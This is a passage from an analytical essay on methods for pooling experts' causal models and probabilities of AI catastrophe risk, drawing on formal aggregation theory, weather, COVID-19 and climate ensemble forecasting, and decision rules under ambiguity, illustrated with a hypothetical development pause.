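|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Expert 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

If the two events were independent in the pooled probabilities, the chance of both would be 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The pooled figure is 0.16, so averaging has created a correlation that neither expert believes in. For two experts with weights w and 1 − w, the gap is w(1 − w) times the product of their disagreements about the two events, or 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.04 here. The gap disappears only if the experts agree about one of the events or one expert has all the weight. Bradley and colleagues credit the general result to Genest and Wagner, who showed that many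 other pooling rules, including geometric averaging, have the same flaw.

Averaging each input and then running the network gives 12%, while running each expert's network and averaging the results gives 16%. Bates used the first procedure when multiplying the average survey answers for Carlsmith's six steps. This procedure underestimates the average of the experts' own totals when the same people are pessimistic about every step. It would have overestimated that average, giving 12% instead of 8%, if expert 1 had instead said 0.1 and 0.6 and expert 2 had said 0.5 and 0.2.

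The false correlation can also mislead a policymaker. In the pooled probabilities, oversight fails 53% of the time when there is an unsafe deployment and 34% of the time when there isn't. Someone who built a network from those figures might draw an arrow from deployment to oversight. They might then conclude that preventing unsafe deployments would reduce oversight failures from 40% to 34%, although both experts would say it would have no effect.

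### Should a pool preserve independence?

Wagner (2011) notes in *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation* that people have often recommended that a pool keep every independence its experts share. Genest and Wagner rejected this requirement, and there is a good argument for doing so. Expert 2 thought an unsafe deployment five times as likely as expert 1 did, so if one happens, the weight on expert 2 should rise from one half to five sixths. This raises the probability of failed oversight to 53%. Someone who doesn't know which expert to trust should therefore treat unsafe deployment and failed oversight as correlated.

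Experts can also agree on an independence for incompatible reasons. Bradley and colleagues describe a group who all think X and Y are independent once Z is known. Some believe that X causes Y through Z, others that Y causes X through Z, and others that the three variables are unrelated. It isn't obvious that pooling should preserve this kind of agreement, but Bradley and colleagues still want it to preserve independence when the experts agree about the causes behind it.

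The two sides are partly answering different questions. A forecaster who wants the chance of both failures should use 16%. A policymaker who wants the effect of preventing unsafe deployments should calculate it in each expert's graph and then average the results, which leaves the probability of failed oversight at 40%.

### Arrows first, numbers second

Bradley and colleagues propose merging the graphs in two stages. The experts first agree on the arrows by some rule. Then, for each variable, they pool only its probabilities given its direct causes in the merged graph. Multiplying these pooled probabilities gives the joint probabilities. In the example, the merged graph would have no arrow between deployment and oversight, and the chance of both failures would be 12%.

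This method lets the group give the cyberattack specialist more weight on cyberattacks and less on China. It also leaves the experts with fewer and easier questions to answer. In the paper's main example, an aid agency consults experts on rainfall, crop yields, political conflict and famine. If each variable has two possible values, pooling the full table would require 15 probabilities from each expert, such as the probability that high rainfall, low yields, low conflict and famine occur together. With the merged graph the paper uses as an illustration, nine simpler probabilities are enough.

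The method is less clear about what to ask an expert who rejects one of the merged arrows. Suppose the group draws an arrow from "pause" to "lost lead", but one expert thinks that pausing has no such effect and that companies pause because they are already falling behind. Asked how likely a company is to lose its lead given that it pauses, the expert could answer in three ways:

- As a question about evidence, the answer is a high number, because a pause is a sign of trouble.
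- As a question about an intervention, the answer is the same number as without a pause.
- As a hypothetical question, the expert would assume that the arrow is real and estimate its strength. Bradley and colleagues say it is unclear how to derive this answer from the expert's own network.

The second reading seems best for a decision about a pause. It also lets the expert's dissent count, because an answer of "no difference" weakens the averaged arrow.

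### How a majority can vote for a loop

The first stage needs a rule for choosing arrows, and majority voting can fail. Suppose three experts disagree about how an AI company's market lead, safety spending and reputation affect one another. The first thinks the lead funds safety spending, which improves the reputation. The second thinks safety spending improves the reputation, which wins customers and so creates the lead. The third thinks the reputation creates the lead, which funds safety spending.

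| Arrow | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead → spending | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Spending → reputation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reputation → lead | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The majority's graph has a loop, even though none of the three individual graphs does. Every variable in the majority's graph depends on another, so there is no first variable from which to start multiplying the probabilities.

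Bradley and colleagues proved that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. If there are at least three variables, no rule for merging graphs can meet all four of these conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule accepts any combination of loop-free graphs.
- **Acyclicity:** the merged graph never has a loop.
- **Unbiasedness:** whether the merged graph has a particular arrow depends only on which experts drew that arrow. The rule also has to be neutral between "arrow" and "no arrow", so that if every expert reversed their answer, the group's answer would reverse too.
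- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no expert whose graph always becomes the merged graph.

The theorem is related to Arrow's theorem about voting. Many combinations of graphs merge without a loop, but no rule of this kind avoids loops for every combination, so a panel has to give up at least one condition.

### What each way out costs

Universal domain is often the easiest condition to give up. If the experts agree on the order of events and allow arrows only from earlier events to later ones, no loop can form. Bradley and colleagues point out that this holds for any voting threshold, even if one expert's vote is enough to include an arrow. In the company example, the graph could have a separate copy of each variable for each year. The lead in one year could then fund safety spending in the next, which could improve the reputation the year after. All three experts might be right about part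 of a cycle. The drawbacks are that the graph needs more variables and the experts have to agree about the timing.

Majority voting is also safe if we can order the experts in a line so that, for every arrow, all its supporters are on one side of all its opponents. With an odd number of experts, the majority's graph is then the middle expert's graph. Whether real experts can be ordered this way is an empirical question.

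A panel could give up neutrality and require a supermajority for each arrow. With n experts and m variables, a threshold guarantees a loop-free result if and only if it is higher than n(m − 1)/m. To see why such a threshold is sufficient, suppose every arrow in a loop met it. Fewer than n/m experts would have rejected each arrow, and since a loop has at most m arrows, fewer than n experts would have rejected at least one of them. Some expert would therefore have accepted the whole loop, which contradicts the assumption that every expert's graph is loop-free.

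With six variables and the 22 participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate, an arrow would need 19 votes to be included. The merged graph would therefore leave out any arrow that only the 11 sceptics or only the 11 concerned participants drew, and so would imply that an effect half the panel believes in does not exist.

Another option is to relax the independence part of unbiasedness. The panel could vote on the arrows one at a time and reject any that would complete a loop. In the company example, the last arrow is rejected even though it has the same two-thirds support as the others, so whoever sets the voting order can choose the result. The panel could instead choose the loop-free graph that differs from the experts' graphs in the fewest places. In this example, the three experts' own graphs tie, each with four differences in total, so the panel would need a tie-breaker.

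Independence can also be undesirable, because judging each link separately can discard a conclusion that every expert shares. Suppose three experts agree that a race between AI companies raises the risk of catastrophe, but one thinks it does so through careless deployment, another through stolen models and the third through war. Each link then gets only one vote out of three, so a majority vote would leave no path from the race to catastrophe, although all three experts think there is one. Bradley and colleagues raise this kind of case but don't offer a solution.

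The remaining conditions are harder to give up. Allowing loops in the graph would go against the usual understanding of causation and require different mathematics. If one trusted expert draws the graph, the group loses what the others know about the arrows, though it could still pool everyone's numbers.

### Merging only compatible models

In *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020) merge models without voting. They merge two models only if the models are compatible, which roughly means that they differ in detail but don't contradict each other. In each model, every variable has an equation that gives its value from the values of its direct causes.

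For two models to be compatible, every variable they share must have the same possible values in both. For each shared variable that at least one model explains, one of the models must also "dominate" the other. In the strict version, a more detailed model dominates a simpler one for a variable C if it meets three conditions:

1. The direct causes of C in the simpler model are its nearest causes in the detailed model, leaving out any variable that the simpler model doesn't contain.
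2. Every path to C from the background factors in the detailed model passes through one of those causes.
3. If someone sets all the other shared variables to any values they like, C takes the same value in both models.

For example, one expert may draw an arrow from "pause" to "lost lead", while another draws a path from "pause" to "lost revenue" to "lost lead". If a pause has the same effect on the lead in both models, the second model dominates for "lost lead". The merged model takes each variable's equation from the dominating model and keeps any variable that appears in only one expert's model. Alrajeh and colleagues prove that the merged model has no loops and that the order of merging doesn't matter. Anything that follows from either expert's model about its own variables also follows from the merged model. One can also use the merged model to test intervening at once on variables that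 no single expert had considered together.

They argue that they avoid the impossibility theorem by rejecting neutrality. When two models have the same variables, the merged model has an arrow only if both experts drew it, so an expert who omits an arrow overrules one who includes it, which they consider reasonable. But the first and third conditions make compatible models with the same variables identical, so this disagreement never arises. Their method actually avoids the theorem by leaving incompatible models unmerged, whereas Bradley and colleagues wanted a rule that accepts any combination of graphs. In the pause example, graphs A and B fail the third condition because a pause lowers the risk in one and raises it in the other.

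Friedenberg and Halpern (2018), in *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas*, allow more mergers by taking into account what each expert has considered. An expert may leave out an arrow because they looked for an effect and found none, or because they never looked. In their example, one chemist has studied how temperature affects a reaction, and another has studied how temperature affects the production of an ingredient. Each has left out the arrow that the other found. Under the strict method, the two graphs contradict each other. For each variable, Friedenberg and Halpern accept the account of the expert who considered more of its causes, provided that account can explain what the other expert observed.

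This distinction matters for AI because people in Field's survey who had never heard of instrumental convergence hadn't necessarily rejected the arrow it implies. Researchers could separate the two cases by asking people which arrows they had considered. The drawback of the more generous method is that it can merge two loop-free models into one with a loop. If one expert draws A → B and C → D, and another draws B → C and D → A, the four arrows form a loop.

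### Putting probabilities on the mergers

When only some of the experts' models are compatible, Alrajeh and colleagues consider every compatible subset and ask how likely it is that exactly those experts are right. If the policymaker has confidence pᵢ in expert i, the weight on a subset I is

p(I) = ∏ pᵢ (experts in I) × ∏ (1 − pⱼ) (all the others) / N

where N makes the weights add up to 1.

In one version of the famine example, expert 1 thinks political conflict causes famine only by reducing crop yields. Expert 2 thinks conflict causes famine directly. Expert 3 agrees with expert 2 and adds that government corruption leads to conflict. The policymaker's confidence in the three experts is 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, respectively. Only the second and third models are compatible, and merging them gives the third.

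| Who is right | Before dividing by N | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Only expert 1 | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Only expert 2 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Only expert 3 | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Experts 2 and 3 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 0.32 |

The policymaker assesses an intervention by adding up the weights of the models in which it works and comparing the total with its cost. Fighting corruption can work only in expert 3's model, which has a weight of 54% when the last two rows are combined. Ending the conflict could work in all the models, depending on their equations.

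This method also averages over models, with mergers added to the list, and it has some of the same weaknesses. The formula assumes that the experts are right or wrong independently of each other and that at least one of them is right. Before the policymaker compared the models, the probability that all the experts were wrong was 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 12%.

### Radicalisation in two prison systems

Alrajeh and colleagues tried their method on a published account of radicalisation in American prisons. They built one model for Camp Hill prison in Pennsylvania and one for the Texas prison system. Both models trace radicalisation to the same three factors: disorder in the prison, the boundary between prisoners and radical communities, and the leadership's sense of mission. Under the equation, radicalisation occurs only when all three factors are in a particular state, so changing any one of them would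 be enough to prevent it.

The models differ on the causes of disorder. In the Pennsylvania model, the causes are corruption, lax management and prisoners' freedom to move around. In the Texas model, they are a rapid rise in the number of inmates, a system in which inmates helped to keep order, and a sense of deprivation. Neither model dominates the other for disorder, so the two aren't fully compatible. But the experts may not disagree, since they were describing different prisons.

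A weaker definition of compatibility allows a merger if each model's missing causes stayed at their usual values. In the merged model, disorder has six causes, but nobody knows what happens when causes from both lists change together. The other option is to split each model into parts and merge only the compatible parts. The parts about the boundary are fully compatible. Alrajeh and colleagues conclude from these parts that rules on prisoners' street clothing, or on religious leaders' freedom to hold services, could affect radicalisation in both places.

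The case study shows that a policymaker can make progress without resolving every disagreement, but it doesn't test whether the advice is good. Neither cause appears in the Texas model, so the conclusion assumes that what mattered in Pennsylvania would matter in Texas too. According to an earlier conference version by Alrajeh and colleagues, a court in Texas banned inmates from helping to keep order and ended racial segregation, and observers considered this effective. The ban acted on disorder, the one factor on which the full models couldn't be merged.

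The two camps in the pause debate could split their graphs in the same way. They might agree on how early detection leads to a shutdown, and could merge those parts while still disagreeing about how a pause affects the lead.

### One graph with every arrow

A panel could draw every expert's arrows in one graph, which turns the disagreement about structure into one about parameters. This works only if the experts mean the same things by the variables, the combined arrows don't form a loop, and the probability tables are general enough to include every expert's rule for combining causes. Friedenberg and Halpern note that a computer can check for loops very quickly.

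The pause example passes these tests. In the enlarged graph, a pause can produce extra safety work, as in graph A, and it can also cost the careful developers their lead, as in graph B. The risk of catastrophe depends on both:

| | Lead kept | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| No extra safety work | 10% | 16% |
| Extra safety work | 4% | Unknown |

Camp A assumes a pause leads to the 4% cell, and camp B assumes it leads to the 16% cell. Averaging the two graphs would never use the fourth cell, because neither graph allows both effects together. The enlarged graph allows both, so somebody has to estimate the missing number for that cell.

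Let s be the probability that a pause produces the extra safety work and l the probability that it loses the lead, and suppose the two are independent. If the effects cancel out when both occur, the missing number is 10%, and the risk after a pause is 10 − 6s + 6l percent. A pause is then better than carrying on if s is greater than l, and better than the emergency response, at 8%, if s − l is greater than 1/3. If instead the new leaders would ignore the safety work, the missing number is 16%. With s and l both at one half, the risk after a pause is then 11.5%, which is worse than carrying on.

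Researchers could study all three numbers, at least in part, by looking at how much safety work gets done during a delay, how often rivals overtake a company that pauses, and whether those rivals adopt other people's safety techniques. Most people would probably put s and l somewhere between zero and one, which neither original graph allows. Averaging graphs A and B is the special case in which we are certain that exactly one of the two effects occurs but unsure which.

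If one expert draws an arrow from market lead to safety spending and another draws it the other way, an enlarged graph can't include both arrows because they would form a loop. If both effects might be real, the panel can reasonably use a separate copy of each variable for each year. If the dispute is about which effect is real, the panel can also keep two graphs and average the results. A disagreement about whether a single arrow raises or lowers the risk is easier to handle, because the experts agree on the arrow and differ only on its numbers.

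Differences in definition cause more trouble because they are easy to miss. Alrajeh and colleagues assume that experts who use the same variable name mean the same thing. But someone could reasonably accept graph B for a pause by one company and graph A for a pause by a whole country. If two experts mean different kinds of pause, a pooled estimate of the arrow from "pause" to "lost lead" describes neither. A shared dictionary of variables, like the one the COVID-19 modellers kept, would reveal the problem, and the panel could then replace "pause" with two variables. The panel would also have to decide whether one company's pause makes a national pause more likely, a relationship that neither expert's graph included.

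## How combined models have performed in other sciences

Testing whether a combined model is accurate requires comparing its forecasts with what happened, because the formal results can't show this. Weather forecasters can make this comparison every day, and epidemiologists could make it every week during the COVID-19 pandemic. Climate scientists can make it only in part, so their problem is the closest of the three to AI risk.

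### Weather

Weather services often make several forecasts of the same thing and treat the spread between them as a measure of uncertainty. Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues (2005), in *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles*, studied an ensemble of five 48-hour forecasts of surface temperature and sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest from January to June 2000. If the spread had measured uncertainty accurately, the observed value would have been equally likely to fall below all five forecasts, above all five, or in any of the four gaps between them, so it would have fallen inside their range two-thirds of the time. Only 29% of observed temperatures and 54% of observed pressures fell inside it.

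The range was too narrow because it reflected only the differences between the forecasts, and all five could also be wrong in the same direction. Raftery and colleagues corrected each forecast for its usual bias and drew a bell curve around it. They then added the five curves, weighting each by the estimated probability that its forecast was the best of the five. They estimated the weights and the width of the curves from the previous 25 days of data. Like the variance of an average over causal graphs, the combined variance includes both the differences between the forecasts and the uncertainty within each one. The raw range leaves out the uncertainty within each forecast.

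The temperature ranges that should have contained two-thirds of the observations compare as follows. Climatology ranges are based only on the region's temperature record.

| Method | Observations inside the range | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Raw range of the five forecasts | 28.7% | 2.5°C |
| Bayesian model averaging | 66.9% | 5.3°C |
| Climatology | 66.7% | 17.2°C |

Averaging in this study made the intervals about twice as wide as the raw ensemble's, though still narrower than climatology's. The extra width was an improvement because the raw ensemble had understated the uncertainty. Jackson and colleagues mistakenly cite the study as evidence that averaging gives narrower intervals than a raw ensemble.

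Averaging also gave a slightly better single forecast, with a typical error of 2.94°C, compared with 3.15°C for the best of the five forecasts. But using past observations to correct the bias in the best forecast reduced its error to 3.01°C, so about two-thirds of the gain came from correcting bias and a third from combining forecasts.

The method dealt well with near-duplicates. In one 25-day period, the third most accurate forecast received a weight of only 3%, because it closely resembled two others that used starting data from the same US agency. Removing it barely changed the results. Ordinary Bayesian model averaging wouldn't have reduced its weight for this resemblance, since copies of a model gain and lose weight together. Raftery and colleagues instead chose all the weights jointly to make the mixture fit recent observations, which is closer to stacking.

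In a temperature forecast for Packwood, Washington, two of the ensemble's five members predicted about 11°C and the other three predicted between 17°C and 19°C. The combined forecast had two peaks, one for each group. Its mean was about 15°C, which no member had predicted, and someone who saw only the mean would have missed the disagreement. The actual temperature was just over 19°C, above all five forecasts but inside the combined forecast's 90% interval.

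All five forecasts came from the same weather model, which the forecasters started from five different estimates of the current weather. The study is therefore good evidence about averaging over uncertain inputs, but it didn't test averaging over rival structures.

### Epidemics

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined models with different structures. Some simulated how infections spread, while others mostly extrapolated recent trends. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored forecasts of weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead, from April 2020 to October 2021. Forecasts scored worse if their intervals were wide or missed the outcome. The paper compared each model with a simple baseline that predicted the coming weeks would be like the last one.

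The ensemble had 39% less error than the baseline, and the best individual model had 37% less. Nine models did no better than the baseline. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome 90% of the time, compared with 31% for one of the models.

The ensemble produced the best forecast less often than any other model, but it was the only one to rank in the top half more than three-quarters of the time. Its small advantage over the best member understates its value to a health agency, which couldn't have known in advance which member would be best. The most accurate model also changed from one phase of the pandemic to the next.

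The ensemble did much worse when the trend changed. It tended to forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) found a more serious version of the same problem in forecasts of cases. While the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves were growing, the 95% intervals contained less than half of the outcomes. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set, the ensemble's intervals missed the reported number of cases in most places, even one week ahead.

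Deaths were easier to forecast than cases, partly because cases rise before deaths do, and no equally clear signal comes before a rise in cases. Only three of the 26 case models assumed that people would change their behaviour during the forecast period, and combining models can't make up for a variable that nearly all of them leave out.

The rule for combining the models may also have hidden some warnings. For case counts, the hub took the median of the models' forecasts at each probability level. If the upper limits from three models were 20,000, 25,000 and 90,000 cases, the median would be 25,000, and raising the highest limit to a million would not change it. Using the median protects the ensemble from one badly wrong model, but it also means that a correct warning from only one model can have little effect on the combined forecast.

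The hub also tried weighting the models by their past performance, but this did no better than the plain median. Lopez and colleagues think this was probably because there was little past data to learn from and teams varied in when they submitted forecasts. Adding models generally improves an ensemble, but each one helps less than the last. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response* reports that Australia's ensemble performed worst in the first Omicron wave, even though all four of its teams were contributing then.

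Two other features of this record limit how far it applies to AI. Forecasts became less accurate the further ahead they went. For the two teams that forecast deaths 20 weeks ahead in every state, errors were roughly three to four times as large as at one week, and estimates of AI risk cover years or decades. The scores also measured how accurate the forecasts were, not how well the models estimated the effects of policy. The hub asked for forecasts that allowed for every possible change in policy and behaviour, although most models were based on one assumed course of events. Nobody could check, for example, what would have happened if a governor had closed the schools a month earlier.

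### Climate

Research groups run the same experiments on their climate models and submit the results to a shared archive, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project. For years, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for the world's governments, mainly used the average and spread of these results, weighting each model equally. Critics called this "model democracy". RealClimate (2021), a blog by climate scientists, said the IPCC's latest assessment had "finally buried" this approach.

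Climate modelling groups are less independent than they look, so agreement between their models is weaker support for a result than the case for equal votes assumed. *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) reports that groups share literature, ideas, data for testing and even sections of code, so different models may have similar biases. *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* (Kuma, 2022) adds that groups often start from a copy of an existing model's code and give it a new name. Few groups publish their code, so outsiders may not realise that two models are related.

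The archive also contains whatever models the groups happened to build. RealClimate calls it an "ensemble of opportunity" and argues that it makes no sense to treat its spread as a probability distribution. An outcome that nine out of ten models predict isn't necessarily 90% likely. Scientists can't settle the matter by checking old forecasts either, because nobody has yet observed the climate predicted for 2100, and a model that reproduces the past century's temperatures can still be wrong about a much warmer world.

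Later schemes give a model more weight if it reproduces past observations well, and less if it has many near-copies. The modeller still has to choose which observations to use and how similar two models must be to count as copies. Two models may also give similar results because both are right, and a scheme that identifies copies by their results would reduce their weight.

Giving each model an equal vote had nevertheless produced reasonable answers for a long time. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022) attributes this largely to the models' range matching other evidence about climate sensitivity, the amount of warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. The range of the newest generation no longer matched. A review of the temperature record, ancient climates and physical processes had put the likely sensitivity at 2.6°C to 4.1°C, but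 18% of the new models were above 5°C, and about 27% were higher than any model in the previous generation. According to Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, the average of the new models warms about 25% faster than the real world has over the past 55 years.

The IPCC therefore produced its own estimates of future warming. It averaged the results of three studies that had adjusted the models' projections to fit observed warming. It then averaged that average with the output of a much simpler model, which it had tuned to the best independent estimates of sensitivity. The resulting projections for 2100 were 0.2°C to 0.7°C lower than the plain average of the models, depending on future emissions.

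Carbon Brief describes a simpler method that gives almost the same global result: drop every model whose short-term warming falls outside the IPCC's likely range. But this discards 40% of the models, including some that may be good at simulating other things, such as drought in the American southwest, which has little to do with a model's overall sensitivity. Researchers can keep all the models by comparing their predictions at 2°C of warming, whenever each model reaches it, instead of their predictions for 2100. The hot models also remain useful for studying unlikely but severe outcomes, since the true sensitivity still has roughly a 5% chance of being above 5°C.

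### Several models of AI risk

In their workshop report, Jackson and colleagues recommend that AI risk analysts follow these fields and use several models, first because different decisions need different models. A regulator who wants to know whether an AI system has crossed a danger threshold needs a model that represents the threshold clearly, while one choosing between safety measures needs a model that represents the causes correctly. Analysts also need several models because nobody knows the correct structure. Jackson and colleagues suggest building models with somewhat different assumptions and comparing or averaging their results. If the results differ, analysts can find out which assumption is responsible, for instance by changing one assumption at a time in one model until it matches the other.

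Models that differ widely on the total may still agree on what to do first. In this invented example, two models estimate the yearly damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks under three possible measures:

| Measure | Damage in model 1 | Damage in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2 billion | $40 billion |
| Faster software repairs | $1 billion | $24 billion |
| Checks on who uses AI systems | $1.4 billion | $30 billion |
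| More police investigators | $1.8 billion | $37 billion |

The estimates differ by a factor of about 20, but both models rank the measures in the same order. If the measures cost the same and the government has already decided to pay for one, it can choose faster repairs without settling which model is right. It does need to settle that to decide whether to pay for any measure at all. If faster repairs cost $5 billion a year, they would cost more than the $1 billion they save in the first model but less than the $16 billion they save in the second.

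Jackson and colleagues also argue that similar estimates from models with different assumptions should increase our confidence. Experience with climate models suggests that this depends on how independent the models are, and most published AI risk models with a number for every step are versions of Carlsmith's. The report also raises the possibility of building AI risk models from shared components, such as a standard list of the steps in a cyberattack. That would save work and make the models easier to compare, but they would also share more errors. Modellers could reduce this problem by sharing definitions and data but drawing their causal graphs separately.

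Averaging also makes sense only for models that estimate the same thing. The models in a weather ensemble all forecast the same quantity, such as temperature, but AI risk models often cover different routes to disaster. In the earlier example, Carlsmith's chain had a probability of 5% and gradual disempowerment had an independent probability of 10%. Averaging the two gives 7.5%, but the chance of at least one happening is 14.5%. Workshop participants warned that many current models may in effect give only a lower bound on the risk because they cover only some of the scenarios. If so, averaging their estimates would still give only a lower bound.

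Some participants liked the idea of a body like the IPCC that would compare independent models of AI risk and publish an overall assessment. They also noted that governments can pressure the IPCC because it works by consensus, and they expected AI companies to press for low estimates in the same way. The IPCC had strong outside evidence when it gave less weight to the climate models that projected the most warming. An AI body that gave less weight to the most alarming risk models would need evidence of similar quality, and none currently exists for the later steps to a catastrophe.

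AI analysts could more easily borrow the idea of comparing climate models at the same level of warming. They could ask what each risk model implies once AI can do the work of the best human researchers, whether that happens in 2027 or 2060. This would separate disagreements about timing from disagreements about what happens next. It would work less well for AI than for climate, because how quickly AI reaches that level may affect the risk.

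### What could be scored

Raftery and colleagues had new temperatures to learn from every day, at many weather stations. Analysts of AI catastrophe have no outcomes to learn from, so they can't correct a risk model's bias, and bias correction accounted for most of the improvement in the single temperature forecast. They are also unlikely to find good weights from past performance, since the COVID-19 hub had far more data and still couldn't improve on a plain median. This favours simple weights over elaborate ones, though the simple ones may still be inaccurate.

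One benefit of averaging doesn't depend on a track record. If forecasts differ and we score them by their squared distance from the outcome, counting a catastrophe as 1 and no catastrophe as 0, the averaged forecast always scores better than the individual forecasts do on average. Lower scores are better. In the pause example, the two graphs put the risk after a pause at 4% and 16%. If no catastrophe happens, their scores average 0.0136, while the averaged forecast of 10% scores 0.0100. If one does happen, the figures are 0.8136 and 0.8100. This shows only that averaging is better than picking a graph at random, and the true risk could still be far from 10%.

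Analysts can score some parts of a risk model, and models of cyberattacks are the best example. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step and the damage from a successful attack. They first estimate these quantities for attackers who use little or no AI. Experts then use AI systems' results on standard tests to estimate how much AI would change each quantity.

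Experiments can test a risk model's estimate of an attacker's chance of success at a given step. Jackson and colleagues describe studies in which novice hackers attempt a task with unrestricted access to an AI model, and suggest comparing the results with the risk model's estimates before adding the results to it. Annual damage totals provide a rougher check. As Murray and colleagues point out, if a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the recorded total barely changes, somebody should review the model. But estimates of the damage vary widely between sources, which often don't record whether the attackers used AI. Attacks made without AI will also become harder to find for comparison as AI spreads into ordinary work.

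Scoring each step separately doesn't test whether the modeller has combined the steps correctly. If an attack has four steps and each succeeds half the time, the whole attack succeeds about 6% of the time if the steps are independent and 50% of the time if they always succeed or fail together. Two models that differ only in this assumption would get identical scores on every step. Trials of the whole attack on a simulated network could distinguish them, although real defenders would adapt in ways that a simulation may not capture.

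There is less data on other AI risks. The lack of biological weapons attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk so far, but it reveals little about which step is holding attackers back. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for harms that spread gradually through society, such as disruption of the labour market. There are no past cases of loss of control from which to list the possible routes to it, let alone estimate their probabilities.

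Climate scientists can use a model's record on past warming to help judge its forecasts, because the same physics governs past and future warming. Scoring AI risk models on small incidents may not show which ones to trust about large ones, because people disagree about whether small failures resemble large ones. If Soares is right that AI systems will go quickly from harmless to overwhelming, a model could predict every minor incident correctly and still fail once the systems become dangerous.

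## Choosing a policy without agreed probabilities: the decision theory

The developers in the pause example have no outcomes to score, so they may never agree on how much weight graph A deserves. They can still compare their options by how badly each could turn out. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys the decision theory for people whose beliefs don't fit a single set of probabilities. Policy analysts have developed a practical method for the same situation, called robust decision making.

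### Worst cases and regrets

Write R(a, G) for the risk of catastrophe if the developers choose option a and graph G is correct. Worst-case choice, which economists call max-min, means choosing the option whose highest risk is lowest:

choose a to minimise: max over G of R(a, G)

The highest risks are 10% for continuing, 16% for pausing and 8% for the emergency response, so the developers would build the emergency response.

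Regret is how much worse an option does under a given graph than the best option for that graph:

regret(a, G) = R(a, G) − min over b of R(b, G)

Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. The best option is a pause under graph A, at 4%, and the emergency response under graph B, at 8%. The regrets, in percentage points, are therefore:

| Option | Graph A | Graph B | Largest regret |
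|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as now | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Pause | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Build emergency response instead | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The developers would again build the emergency response. Neither rule needs a weight for either graph, though both use the probabilities inside each graph. Both rules also avoid double-counting models, because copies of a graph don't change the highest risk or the largest regret.

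The two rules respond differently to a pessimistic graph. Suppose someone adds a graph in which the risk is 50% whatever the developers do. Every option now has the same worst case, so worst-case choice can no longer rank them. The minimax regret choice stays the same, because no option does better than any other in the new graph, so every option has zero regret there.

### How the list changes the choice

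A weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody wants can change the choice between two others. Suppose the developers are also considering a short pause, with half the effect of a full one under either graph. The short pause's largest regret is 5 points, so they still prefer the emergency response. Then someone proposes a very long pause, which would reduce the risk to 2% under graph A but raise it to 22% under graph B.

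| Option | Risk under A | Risk under B | Largest regret before | Largest regret after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as now | 10% | 10% | 6 | 8 |
| Short pause | 7% | 13% | 5 | 5 |
| Pause | 4% | 16% | 8 | 8 |
| Long pause | 2% | 22% | – | 14 |
| Build emergency response instead | 8% | 8% | 4 | 6 |

The long pause has by far the largest regret, but adding it to the list makes the short pause the best choice. One defense of this is that the long pause shows how much safety the emergency response gives up if graph A is right. But it also lets whoever writes the list influence the result by including an option that can't win. Worst-case choice doesn't have this problem, since an option's highest risk doesn't depend on the other options.

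Removing an option can also change the result. If the emergency response turns out to be impossible, leaving only continuing and a full pause, each has a largest regret of 6 points, so minimax regret ranks them equally.

Both rules depend on which graphs are on the list. Suppose a third graph is added for the earlier possibility that companies take more chances when they trust the emergency response. In this graph, building the emergency response raises the risk to 20%, and the risk is 10% under the other two original options. The highest risks across all three graphs are then 10% for continuing, 16% for pausing and 20% for the emergency response, and the largest regrets are 6, 8 and 10 points respectively. Under either rule, the developers would now choose to continue, even if they all thought the third graph had only a 1% chance of being right.

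### Aversion to ambiguity

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that lies between averaging and worst-case choice. Ambiguity here means not knowing which probabilities are right. A person who follows the rule gives each option f a score and chooses the option with the highest one:

score(f) = E_μ[ φ( E_π[u(f)] ) ]

Here u is the utility of an outcome, and π is one of the sets of probabilities the person considers possible. The inner average, E_π, is an option's expected utility if π is correct. The person applies an increasing function φ to that figure, then averages over the possible πs with weights μ. If φ is a straight line, this is the same as Bayesian model averaging. If φ bends downwards, bad results count for more than equally large good ones, so the person avoids options that do well under one graph and badly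 under another.

In the pause example, if survival has a utility of 1 and catastrophe a utility of 0, expected utility under a graph is 1 minus the risk. A convenient choice is φ(x) = −(1 − x)ᵏ, which favours the policy with the lowest average of riskᵏ across the graphs. With k = 2 and equal weights on the graphs, a pause with risks of 4% and 16% is as bad as a known risk of about 11.7%, the square root of the average of 4² and 16². Continuing is now better than pausing, although both have an average risk of 10%.

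The more averse the developers are to ambiguity, the surer of graph A they must be before they prefer a pause to the emergency response:

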